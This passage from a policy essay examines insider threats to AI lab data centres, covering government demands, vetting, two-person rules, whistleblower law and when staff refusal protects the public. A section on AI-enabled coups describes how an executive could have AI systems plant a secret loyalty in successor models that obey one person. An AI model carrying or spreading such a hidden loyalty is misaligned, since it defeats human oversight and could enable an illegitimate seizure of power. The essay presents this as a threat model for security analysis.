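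The government's aims also conflicted. In a memorandum a week before the letter, the president had told security agencies to help willing labs protect their models, including by helping to vet their staff. Lifting the controls settled the matter only for those two models, and Just Security warns that the department could impose the same controls on any lab's next model.

A lab's leadership might reasonably respond by building a nationality-checking system before the next letter arrives. The system would reduce the disruption, but it would also make it easier for a government to demand that the lab exclude particular nationalities.

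### When Google's staff objected

Anthropic's leadership refused work that the military wanted. At Google in 2018, the leadership had accepted the work and its staff objected.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help its analysts review drone footage, which was arriving faster than people could watch it. Google supplied software that could pick out objects such as vehicles. The company said the software was for non-offensive uses and that it flagged images for people to review. Many employees found the distinction between offensive and non-offensive uses unconvincing, because analysts could use the results to choose targets.

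The contract became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. Pichai then published principles in which the company promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

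Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than 5% of them signed. The signers succeeded partly because skilled AI engineers were hard to replace and the contract was small compared with the company's other business. Data-centre guards and technicians usually have neither advantage. It also helped that Google's leaders cared about the company's reputation among engineers they hoped to hire.

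The protest changed what Google did but had less effect on the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir. The protest succeeded for people who thought it was wrong for Google to take part, but not for those who hoped to prevent the military from using AI on drone footage.

For the Pentagon, Maven was also a case of supplier risk, because it lost Google as a supplier even though Google's leadership had agreed to its terms. When executives accept a government's demand for "all lawful uses", that does not mean the people who do the work have agreed too.

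In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Google now commits to human oversight, testing and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which leaves much more room for military work. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini as its first model. Hegseth's order in January to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts applies to Google as well as Anthropic.

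Some Google employees still disagree with this direction. In March 2026, a group of Google and OpenAI staff, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief at the D.C. Circuit in support of Anthropic. They publicly backed a competitor against a customer of their own employers. Public dissent like this may embarrass an AI company's leadership, but it is very different from sabotage.

### Allied soldiers who opened fire

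An armed partner can pose a more direct danger, even when its government is friendly. During the war in Afghanistan, members of the Afghan army and police sometimes attacked the foreign troops who were training them or fighting beside them. Austin Long, a political scientist who studies security, treats this as an insider threat in *Green-on-Blue Violence* (2016), a chapter in a book edited by Bunn and Sagan. (In military colour codes, green stands for local allies and blue for one's own side.)

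These attacks were rare until 2011. The *Long War Journal*, a website that tracked the conflict, counted five in 2010, 16 in 2011 and 44 in 2012. The 2012 attacks killed about 60 coalition troops, roughly 15% of the coalition's deaths that year.

The attackers were still a tiny minority. In 2012, the worst year for these attacks, Afghanistan had roughly 340,000 soldiers and police, and there was about one attack for every 7,700 of them. But coalition soldiers had no way to know which Afghan colleagues would attack them, and the political effects were out of proportion to the number of deaths. After an Afghan soldier killed four French soldiers in January 2012, France suspended its training work and brought forward its withdrawal.

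The Taliban and the coalition disagreed about the causes of the attacks. The Taliban claimed many of them as the work of its infiltrators. The coalition's commander, General John Allen, estimated in August 2012 that the Taliban was behind only about a quarter, including cases in which it had influenced or pressured someone already in the force. Coalition officials attributed most of the rest to personal quarrels, stress and cultural offence. Anger at the coalition as a whole also seems to have contributed. In February 2012, news broke that American troops had burned copies of the Quran at Bagram air base. Within about two weeks, attackers who belonged to Afghan forces or were inside government buildings had killed six American soldiers.

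Each side had a reason to favour its own account. The Taliban wanted to seem able to reach its enemies anywhere, while the coalition wanted to show that the Afghan army was basically loyal. Many attackers died or escaped, so investigators often couldn't question them. The categories also overlap, because a soldier furious after an insult is easier for the Taliban to recruit.

In response, the coalition appointed "guardian angels", armed soldiers whose only job was to watch over colleagues working with Afghan troops. It also told its personnel to carry loaded weapons on base, sent in more counterintelligence staff, and temporarily restricted joint operations by small units in September 2012. Afghan authorities re-examined the backgrounds of thousands of recruits and dismissed hundreds of soldiers.

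Attacks fell to about a dozen in 2013. The countermeasures may have helped, but Afghan forces were also taking over most of the fighting, so fewer foreign troops worked beside them. The two effects are hard to separate, partly because reducing contact was one of the countermeasures.

Protection also strained the trust that the coalition needed for its mission of training and advising in Afghanistan. An Afghan officer could hardly miss the armed foreigner watching him during a meeting. If insults caused some of the attacks, such visible suspicion could have caused more.

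An AI project is unlikely to face anything as extreme as the Afghan attacks, which took place in a war, among heavily armed people, with an enemy actively trying to recruit them. The case is relevant mainly where soldiers or armed police guard a site, which could become more common if governments start treating data centres as military assets. Even if a lab and a defence ministry reach an agreement, some of the several hundred soldiers guarding a site may want something else.

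### Data centres in another country

A lab that uses a data centre abroad depends on a government that voters in the lab's own country don't elect, and that may not be elected at all. The host state can legally control the electricity supply, license the guards, decide who gets a visa and send in the police.

The largest planned example is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the governments of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced in May 2025. G42, an Emirati technology company, is building it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, G42's one-gigawatt project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

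Under the main security terms the two governments published, American companies will operate the data centres and manage the cloud services. The governments will jointly regulate access to the computing power, which they have reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent anyone from diverting the chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements.

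These terms mostly address the American government's fear that chips or computing power would reach China. They do much less to limit the host's own power over the site. An American company that employs every technician in the building still needs Emirati electricity, visas for its staff and the goodwill of the police outside. A lab that runs its model there must also keep a copy of the weights in the UAE, although it can encrypt them.

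Economists have long studied a similar problem with mines and oil wells. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. A foreign company is in a strong position before it invests because it can go elsewhere. Once it has dug the mine, it can't move it, so the host country can demand higher taxes or more control.

A data centre fits this pattern up to a point. To use invented figures, if a company spends $10 billion on a site and could recover only $4 billion by leaving, it will put up with demands that cost it almost $6 billion. But chips go out of date much faster than a mine runs out. The host will want the next generation of chips within a few years, and the American government can refuse to license their export. The UAE therefore has a strong reason to keep its promises as long as the best chips come from companies that the United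 States controls. An Emirati company is building the Abu Dhabi site, so the site's American users probably have less to lose by leaving.

That incentive protects against a host that wants more chips and plans years ahead. It would be less reliable in a crisis, when a government might care more about what the computers in its territory could do for it that week. The host may also be unable to protect the site even if it wants to, as when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026.

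## Which protections work against disloyal or coerced staff?

An AI lab can do little about what a government wants, but it has much more control over who enters its buildings and what one person can do there alone. The draft SL5 standard of March 2026 sets out how a lab could use that control. Banks and nuclear sites have long used its main measures, such as vetting people before they start, monitoring them afterwards and requiring two people for the most dangerous acts. The evidence is least encouraging for vetting, which employers often try first.

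### What the SL5 draft would require

Thiergart and colleagues propose giving every job one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenLs), based on how close it brings someone to the most advanced models and the systems that protect them. Everyone would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. The checks and obligations would increase with each level.

| Tier | Checks | Obligations |
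|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Keep secrets and accept monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their references | Give notice of travel; accept dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | The closest monitoring | Special rules for handling weights; restrictions after leaving the job |

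The lab would repeat its screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest.

The strictest rules apply in "Red Zones", the shielded areas that hold the protected machines and every place from which staff can reach them, including offices. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Everyone except SenL-5 staff, including SenL-4 engineers and suppliers' technicians, would need a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the lab would log what the escorted person did. The draft also calls for *dual authorisation*, a form of the two-person rule in which two people must approve a sensitive operation. For operations on the weights, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian.

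Thiergart and colleagues leave the detailed definition of each tier to a separate document, but the access rules largely determine how physical operators would be treated. A cleaner, or an engineer who came to fix a pump, would probably be in a low tier and could work in a Red Zone only with a custodian watching. A technician who worked on the racks there every day would need either a permanent escort or the full SenL-5 treatment, including interviews, close monitoring and restrictions on later jobs.

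Guards are harder to assign to a clearance tier. A guard who checks badges at the outer gate never needs to enter a Red Zone. But when an alarm goes off inside one, the draft requires a response within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or fifteen if staff have locked it away. A guard below SenL-5, the highest tier, couldn't go in alone, so the lab would have to clear some contract guards to that tier or keep custodians ready to accompany them at any hour.

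Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and describe the five tiers as the closest a company can get to government clearances. They want dual authorisation partly because they don't trust the vetting to stop a skilled adversary. A later working text, the SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, lets labs choose between the tiered vetting and a formal partnership with the government, which would provide the strongest assurance but might need a new law.

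### Looking for one saboteur among 10,000 people

Even very accurate monitoring produces mostly false alarms when saboteurs are rare. Suppose a lab has 10,000 staff and contractors, including one saboteur, and its checks catch 97% of saboteurs but wrongly flag 5% of loyal people. The checks would flag about 500 loyal people and at most one saboteur. These numbers are invented, although 97% is the share of saboteurs in the Carnegie Mellon study who had already worried a colleague or supervisor.

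The checks flag about 500 loyal people, which is 5% of 9,999, and will very probably flag the saboteur too. The chance that any one flagged person is the saboteur is

0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 499.95) ≈ 0.2%

The table shows what happens when the lab changes its approach.

| What changes | Loyal people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is the saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 0.2% |
| The checks catch every saboteur | 500 | 0.2% |
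| The checks wrongly flag only 1% of loyal people | 100 | 1% |
| Everyone flagged goes through a second, independent check that is just as accurate | 25 | 4% |
| Only 100 people, including the saboteur, can do serious damage, and the lab checks only them | 5 | 16% |
| The lab looks for a rarer sign, which half of saboteurs and 0.01% of loyal people show | 1 | 33% |

Catching more saboteurs makes almost no difference because nearly everyone flagged is loyal. A second check helps, but probably less than the table suggests, since a debt or quarrel that triggers one check is likely to trigger the other. Reducing the number of people who can do serious damage helps much more. This is the best argument for the SL5 tiers, and it holds even if the vetting is poor.

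If the lab suspends all 500 of these loyal people, it gives each of them a grievance. If one in 1,000 of them later turned against the lab as a result, the search for one saboteur would create an average of 0.5 new ones. Quietly checking the records or having a friendly conversation would be a safer first response.

Studies of real crimes also give reason to doubt vetting. Hoffman and colleagues examined 62 insider crimes for RAND. In these cases, three organisations had thoroughly screened people who later robbed them, and had searched for criminal records. One also used a lie detector and asked applicants the same questions several times to catch inconsistencies. Two of the insiders who passed such checks had been employed for only three years, so the checks were not especially old. Hoffman's team thought poor screening might have contributed to six of the 30 crimes that insiders committed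 without outside help. They also cite a 1980 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which found that better screening could have prevented only 15% of insider incidents.

Few insiders are professional criminals, so most have no record for a background check to find. Weak supervision played a part in 21 of the 62 crimes, weak auditing in 10, and leaving one person in sole charge of something valuable in 8. These judgments were made with hindsight, but they suggest that a lab with limited money should pay for supervisors before paying for longer background checks.

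However, this evidence somewhat understates the value of vetting. The cases show that thorough checks miss some people, but not how many they keep out, because studies of insider crime don't include thieves whom companies refused to hire. Vetting may also deter dishonest people from applying.

### Why nobody stopped Nidal Hasan

People sometimes fail to act even on warnings much stronger than a flag in a monitoring system. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people and wounded 32 at Fort Hood in November 2009, according to *A Ticking Time Bomb* (Lieberman and Collins, 2011), the report of a US Senate investigation. During his medical training, an instructor and a colleague had each called him a "ticking time bomb". He had justified suicide bombing and said there was a risk that Muslims in the US military would kill fellow service members. The officers who kept promoting him "knew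 full well of his problematic behavior", according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *“Ticking Time Bomb” Fort Hood Massacre Could Have Been Prevented*.

Hasan's colleagues noticed the warnings and talked about them, but nobody filed a formal complaint that could have removed him. Bunn and Sagan give several reasons. Removing an officer was slow and meant a lot of work for whoever started the process, and the Army wanted to keep its psychiatrists. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. Hasan was also about to move from the Walter Reed hospital to Fort Hood, so his superiors could get rid of the problem by doing nothing. Officers say a poor performer is "packaged for export" when he is given good reviews so that another command will take him.

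The Army's record-keeping made this easy. The Army kept detailed files only at each base and destroyed them when an officer moved on. The evaluations that went with an officer to the next post consisted mainly of yes-or-no answers and an overall rating. All of Hasan's were positive, and some described his obsession with extremism as praiseworthy research.

Those evaluations then misled investigators who had never met him. An FBI-led terrorism task force in San Diego found emails between Hasan and a suspected terrorist and passed them to its counterpart in Washington. The Washington office read the evaluations, decided the emails were research and did not interview any of his colleagues. The San Diego task force thought this inquiry was "slim" but dropped the matter to avoid a confrontation. Each office believed the other was watching his later messages.

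Hindsight makes the case look easier than it was. Lieberman and Collins acknowledge that investigators must choose among a vast number of leads every day, and that nobody had specific information about the time or place of the attack. But very few officers both defend suicide bombers to their colleagues and write to a suspected terrorist. Signs this rare resemble the last row of the table, where a flag has a good chance of being right and the lab has only one or two people to investigate.

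A data centre could easily repeat the Army's mistakes. A security company can move a troublesome guard to another client's site, and if the complaints stay at the old site, the new client will see a clean record. A lab could require its contractors to pass on serious complaints when they transfer staff. It also needs to make one person responsible for deciding what to do about each report, because at Fort Hood so many people could leave the decision to somebody else.

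### How much two people help

A lab can use the two-person rule without knowing who is disloyal. Suppose 1% of staff would betray the lab if they could. If the lab picks two people independently, the chance that both are disloyal is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, a hundredth of the chance for one person.

The weak point of a two-person rule is its assumption that the two people act independently, because a disloyal person can try to recruit their partner. If 1% of staff are disloyal and one in ten partners would join them, the chance of failure is 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. That is a tenth of the 1% risk without the rule, but ten times the 0.01% expected if the two people were independent.

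Conspiracies among insiders are common enough to matter, and probably more common than the usual figure of about 10% implies. Of the 62 crimes in the RAND study by Hoffman and colleagues, 12 (19%) were conspiracies among insiders alone, and another eight involved several insiders working with outsiders. Together, these are almost a third of the crimes. Bunn and Sagan give the 10% figure for the same set of crimes.

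Neither figure measures how often a partner would agree to help, because a plan that collapsed when a loyal colleague refused left no crime to include in the sample. Most of the 12 groups needed only one person to reach what they stole. Hoffman and colleagues think the partners mainly gave each other the courage to go through with it, so a rule that puts the same two people together every night might even help a conspiracy form.

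The draft SL5 standard builds on rules from NIST, the US standards agency, which suggests rotating the people who share these duties. Rotation gives partners less time to build the trust that a conspiracy needs, but it also gives a disloyal person more people to ask. If one in ten staff would join a conspiracy, somebody with 12 partners in a year has a 72% chance of being paired with at least one of them, compared with 10% for somebody with a single partner. They would still have to work out which partner was willing, and each wrong guess could lead to a report. Rotation is therefore probably worthwhile if staff report such approaches, but may be harmful if they don't.

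A two-person rule also fails when people ignore it. A Nevada bank prohibited employees from opening the vault alone but didn't enforce the policy, and a supervisor came back at night with two accomplices and took $2.7 million. At an armoured-car company in Chicago, a guard persuaded the two colleagues on his shift to leave the building, then let in six accomplices, who helped him steal $4.3 million.

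Software can enforce a two-person rule more reliably than a tired manager can. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person knows the whole key. One person then can't help the other just by ignoring what they do, although they could still hand over their half.

Coercion needs a different adjustment. The gang that robbed the Northern Bank defeated its two-person rule because it knew which two key-holders to threaten. A lab could make this much harder by having a computer choose the second approver at random when somebody asks to move the weights. With 20 custodians to choose from, a gang holding the family of only one would have a 5% chance of getting the approver it needed. A compulsory delay of a day or two would also help, since kidnappers want to finish quickly and someone may notice that the family is missing. Both measures protect the staff as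 well as the weights, because criminals have less reason to threaten someone who can't give them what they want.

None of these protections prevents physical sabotage. Software can refuse to copy the weights until two people approve, but it can't stop someone from breaking a cooling pipe. The lab has to rely on a second person in the room who is awake and understands what the first is doing. Microsoft's digital escorts often lacked that understanding. SenL-5 vetting might establish that an escort is loyal, but it wouldn't give them the technical knowledge to recognise sabotage.

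### Pay, fair treatment and reliability programmes

Most of the advice on keeping staff loyal comes from experts' experience, and few people have measured whether it works. One exception is *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), in which Jerald Greenberg studied three factories owned by the same company. The company temporarily cut pay by 15% at two of them and left it unchanged at the third. Theft rose at both factories with the pay cut, but much less at the one where managers explained the reasons fully and showed some sympathy.

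This is better evidence than most because it includes a comparison group. It also suggests fair treatment can reduce theft even when pay stays the same, which would fit the earlier model of an operator's choice, where resentment mattered more than wages. However, factory workers who take tools home after a pay cut may be nothing like someone who sells model weights to a foreign government.

Hoffman and colleagues cite another study, by Lipman and McGraw, which found that employees who felt a long-term commitment to their employer were less likely to steal. This could mean that commitment prevents theft, or that honest people are more likely to stay. The museum that rewarded its guards for long service was acting on the idea that commitment prevents theft, but nobody tested it.

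The evidence for complaint channels, which Bunn and Sagan recommend, is weaker still. But a lab has good reason to hear complaints, because a guard who reports that a door won't lock improves security whether or not being heard makes the guard more loyal.

Nuclear organisations combine many of these measures in a *personnel reliability programme*. They check people before giving them access, then keep checking for problems such as heavy drinking, debt or mental illness, and can suspend someone's access before anything goes wrong. Britain's Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) applies a similar approach to companies. It lists good practices in leadership, risk assessment, screening, monitoring, discipline and culture, but the list isn't evidence that they work.

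Such programmes look for unreliable people, so they have little chance of finding someone who breaks the rules on principle. In one of the RAND cases, two men who had served in the US nuclear navy passed the screening that the American Nuclear Society recommends, including a well-known personality test. They may have been honest, sober and solvent, but they then vandalised fuel at the commercial nuclear plant where they worked, because they believed it was stored unsafely and wanted people to know.

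One failure doesn't mean that the programmes are useless, but their effect is hard to measure because serious nuclear crimes are so rare. Suppose 100 sites had a programme and 100 did not, and each site without one suffered a serious theft once every 1,000 years on average. Over ten years, we would expect one theft across all the sites without a programme. If the programme halved the risk, we would expect 0.5 thefts across the sites with one, and that difference would be too small to distinguish from chance.

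These programmes can also encourage people to hide their problems. A technician who would lose their job for admitting to depression or gambling debts has a strong reason to keep quiet, and an outsider trying to recruit them could exploit a secret debt. Suspending access without cutting pay would reduce this danger, though it costs more.

### What the protections cost

Every escort takes somebody away from other work. If outside engineers and cleaners spend a combined 50 hours a day in a site's Red Zones and each needs their own escort, the lab has to fill more than six full shifts a day with people whose only task is to watch them. The escorts must be SenL-5 custodians, who are the hardest staff to find and vet.

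For researchers, the main drawback is separation. Governments protect secrets by dividing information so that each person knows only a small part. In *Security*, a talk to AI specialists, Thiergart (2025) said that doing this as strictly as secret US programmes do would reduce AI labs' productivity too much. She added that government clearances take too long for the industry, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside the machines. A lab that adopted every measure in the draft might therefore fall behind a competitor that adopted none, which gives all labs a reason to wait.

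In April 2026, the Pentagon's vetting agency, DCSA, announced in *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) that it would stop periodic reinvestigations of cleared contractor staff. They must instead submit an updated questionnaire every five years, while the agency monitors them continuously. An SL5 lab would rescreen people every 13 to 18 months, partly because it can't search government records in the same way. Its staff would do paperwork more often than many people with access to state secrets, and the lab would probably learn less from it.

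California law restricts the background checks many labs can run. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that pays another company to investigate someone's character or background must explain the inquiry in writing and get the person's written permission. The person can also ask for a copy of the report. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which campaigns against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see counterintelligence assessments.

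Lyons has a point, since a spy who read the report would learn what the lab knew. But in the earlier example, about 500 loyal people came under suspicion for every saboteur. Most of them would benefit from seeing a report that contained a mistake, such as another person's records or a wrong explanation for a payment to a relative. Weakening the law would help the lab catch a few dangerous people but make it harder for many innocent people to clear their names.

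The burden would fall most heavily on foreign staff. Just Security cites a study in which 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. Suppose that 1,000 of a lab's 10,000 staff came from one country, and that each was twice as likely as the other staff to be a saboteur. Dismissing all 1,000 would remove only about 18% of the risk of having a saboteur, because the other 9,000 account for the rest. The lab would also lose at least 999 innocent people, some of whom might join a rival.

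### Technology control plans and help from Washington

Defence firms and chipmakers manage foreign employees' access to restricted technology with a *technology control plan*, a written set of rules on who may see what and under which conditions. The US Commerce Department expects a plan to cover physical security, computer security, screening and training. It also expects commitment from managers and regular self-assessment.

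Just Security recommends that AI labs adapt these plans and match screening to the damage a person's access could do. For most employees, labs would only check their legal status and search government lists. They would look more closely at staff who test whether an unreleased model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and most closely at the few who could move the weights. Labs would also have to log what people ask a model and what it answers, because a model can produce restricted information that was never in any file.

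The closer review would look at contacts and conduct. A US arms export rule already allows companies to screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with people there. This is fairer than excluding a nationality and better aimed at coercion, because a government can most easily threaten people whose families or money are within its reach. It will still cause trouble for employees who regularly phone family in those countries.

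A control plan can't remove every legal barrier. American export rules make exceptions for citizens of some partner countries but have no comparable ones for Chinese citizens. A lab may need a separate licence for each Chinese employee who will see controlled technology, and must keep that person away from it while the application is pending. The policy is to refuse such licences for military technical data. A control plan also does little about an American engineer with a grudge, because its main purpose is to comply with rules on foreign access.

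President Trump offered labs help with vetting in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June 2026. The memorandum is addressed to the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, which can search secret records that no private investigator can see. Just Security suggests that these agencies could withhold the sensitive details and give the lab only a recommendation about access.

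This would get around Lyons's objection to California's law, but anyone the agencies rejected might never find out why. It would also give the government influence over whom a lab employs. That could be uncomfortable for a company in Anthropic's position, which would be suing one part of the government while asking another to vet its staff. Most guards and many technicians work for other firms, so the lab would need those firms to take part too.

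### What labs do now

Labs publish little about how they vet or monitor the people around their models. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it required two people to authorise access to the weights. But its policy at the time did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders. RAND says that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the more basic measures against the theft of algorithmic secrets, but this guess doesn't cover the higher security levels.

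Some labs are preparing for stricter rules. Security chiefs and engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though this doesn't commit their employers to follow it. Thiergart's team is now building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with leading labs, according to MATS, a research training programme. The team wants any lab to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. But labs may not decide to, and RAND doubts that voluntary commitments are enough when companies are under pressure from competitors.

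## When does an operator's refusal protect the public?

Escorts, monitoring and two-person rules make it harder for an operator to act against leadership. They protect the public only as long as leadership deserves obedience. An engineer who refuses an order to hide a dangerous test result also acts against leadership, but that refusal benefits the public.

### The case against perfect loyalty

The argument has three premises:

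1. Leaders are sometimes badly wrong, and a few try to take power they have no right to.
2. A large project needs many people to carry out its leaders' plans.
3. People who can refuse to help limit what their leaders can do.

If all three are true, a project whose staff would obey any order has lost a safeguard, so it isn't safe to aim for perfect loyalty. This doesn't make disloyalty good, but a guard who would refuse only plainly criminal orders is about as reliable as a decent employer could want.

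Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that someone who ends up seizing power may start with much more modest aims, or believe that holding back would lead to catastrophe. They don't estimate how many leaders would seize power if they could.

How much refusal protects the public depends on how many people a plan needs. The table uses an invented 10% chance that each person will refuse a criminal order, whatever the others do.

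| People the plan needs | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

Refusal protects the public much less if the leader can replace whoever refuses. Even if 90% of people would say no, a leader who needs one helper and can ask ten people has a 65% chance of finding one.

In October 1973, President Nixon wanted to fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy refused too, but Nixon needed only one willing official, and the next in line fired Cox. The refusals still mattered because the public outcry helped start the impeachment process, and Nixon resigned the following August.

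### Moscow, August 1991

Plotters usually need more than one helper to take over a country by force. On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next day, they announced that they had taken power, and they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, denounced them from the Russian parliament building, which large crowds gathered to protect.

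The plotters prepared to storm the building on the night of 20 August. They counted on the KGB's elite Alpha unit, but its officers balked, several generals held back, and the assault never took place. Three protesters died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The coup collapsed the next day.

It is hard to say how much of this was conscience. Alpha's officers later said they had refused, but they had good reason to say so once the coup had failed, and the plotters may never have given a final order. Some commanders seem to have been waiting to see who would win. But hesitation was enough to protect the crowd, because the plan depended on these men and they could stop it without fighting.

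One person's hesitation can also make others hesitate. Davidson and colleagues think coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who expects no one else to join a coup has a good reason to stay out of it.

### How AI could remove the limit

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers today, but Davidson and colleagues argue that a leader could eventually replace them with advanced AI systems that obey one person. They worry most about armed forces, where robots might replace soldiers like those in Moscow.

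A chief executive might also tell the AI systems that do a lab's research to build a secret loyalty to the executive into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, and an army could eventually buy systems that secretly obeyed the executive. Raising a private army today is slow and visible because it takes so many people, but AI systems and robots could do the work without anyone who might raise the alarm.

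Even partial automation can make a refusal less likely. In the table, cutting the number of people a plan needs from 100 to ten raises the chance that nobody refuses from 0.003% to 35%.

Davidson and colleagues describe AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote in April 2025, and they give no probability for a coup. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it not to keep that power for itself, which might deter a careful leader, though perhaps not a reckless one.

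If AI replaced a lab's researchers first, its guards and technicians would become more important as a check, because people would still have to power and repair the machines that run the models, and they could refuse.

### Can anyone rely on refusal?

The caution that stopped the assault in Moscow can let a coup succeed elsewhere, because small groups can seize power when the rest of the army stays out of the way. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Sixty soldiers were enough to depose the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

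This is a good reason not to rely on refusal alone, but it doesn't justify taking away operators' ability to refuse. A safeguard that fails half the time is still worth having if it has few drawbacks, and courts, legislatures and a free press can back it up.

A harder problem is that an act one guard considers conscientious may be sabotage to another. Rodney Wilkinson thought he was right to bomb Koeberg, and many people agree with him. Indira Gandhi's bodyguards presumably thought they were right to shoot her. An employer that told its staff to follow their consciences could not know in advance what their consciences would lead them to do.

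It can, however, judge what people do instead of why they do it. Someone who openly refuses an order withholds only their own help, and leadership can argue with them, discipline them or find somebody else. A project can afford this even when the reasons are poor. It can't afford bombs, however good the reasons. (Open refusal can still be dangerous in an emergency, so a guard who would not respond to certain alarms ought to tell the employer before taking the post.)

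People acting alone may also be mistaken, and the risk grows with their number. Suppose that 100 technicians work on a safe training run, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is dangerous. If each would sabotage the run on that belief, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. When any one of many people can act alone, the most mistaken person may decide for everyone, a problem philosophers call the *unilateralist's curse*.

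If the technicians reported their worries to a reviewer who agreed with one false alarm in 20, the chance of stopping the safe run would fall to about 5%. But the reviewer also has to recognise a real danger, and one who answers to leadership may be too ready to dismiss it.

### From refusal to sabotage

A technician who believes a training run is unsafe has several choices, which differ in how open they are, whether anyone can undo them and how much harm they do if the technician is wrong.

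| Act | What the technician does | Is it open? | Can anyone undo it? | Harm if the technician is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Tells a manager that they won't work on the run | Yes | Yes, a colleague can do the work | A short delay |
| Resignation | Leaves the job | Yes, if they give the reason | Mostly, the lab can hire someone else | Lost income and the cost of a replacement |
| Lawful whistleblowing | Reports the danger to a body the law names | To that body, though perhaps not to the lab | Partly, the body can find nothing wrong | An unnecessary investigation |
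| Leaking | Gives confidential files to a journalist | Usually not | No | Rivals may learn the lab's secrets |
| Sabotage | Secretly damages the cooling | No | Sometimes, after costly repairs | Months of lost work, perhaps injuries |

Openness also separates refusing a duty from sabotage. A technician who says "I won't repair that server" has refused, but one who only pretends to repair it has committed sabotage, because the lab doesn't know it needs to send somebody else.

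If the run is unsafe, an operator's open refusal may achieve little, since a colleague can take over within the hour. Refusal worked better for Google's engineers over Project Maven because thousands of people protested together and the company couldn't easily replace them. Resignation also removes the person who noticed the danger.

Sabotage might stop the run for longer, but the lab could restart it from a saved copy at another site. The lab would also probably treat the damage as a crime to investigate rather than a warning about the model. Reporting has the best chance of ending the run for good, if someone with the power to stop it listens.

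A data-centre technician sees servers and cables, but probably not the results of safety tests. If they learned that a manager had ordered staff to disconnect a monitoring system, they would have an excellent reason to report it but a poor reason to wreck a cooling plant, because the order could have an innocent explanation that they are in no position to know.

Sabotage is easier to defend when the harm is grave and imminent and lawful ways of objecting are unavailable. South Africa's government denied most of its people the vote and had banned the ANC, so Wilkinson had few lawful ways to oppose it. A technician in a democracy can rarely make the same claim. A coup could change that, since the plotters may take control of the officials who would receive the technician's report.

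### Whom do whistleblower laws protect?

Reporting can be expensive even for well-paid staff. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A contract guard has less money at stake but probably has less in savings, and is less likely to get press attention.

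California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was meant to make reporting safer at the companies that build the most advanced models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an employee's protection depends on their role. The law protects employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. It protects other employees only when they report a violation, which includes a breach of SB 53 itself.

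A danger counts as catastrophic only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. California can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages.

California's new AI safety law does not extend its whistleblower protections to contractors. Early drafts included them, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 took them out, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that protecting too many people would let more of them use the law unfairly against companies, and that companies also worried about their trade secrets. But federal laws protect contractors in aviation, railways and motor vehicles,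 which are industries that also have trade secrets.

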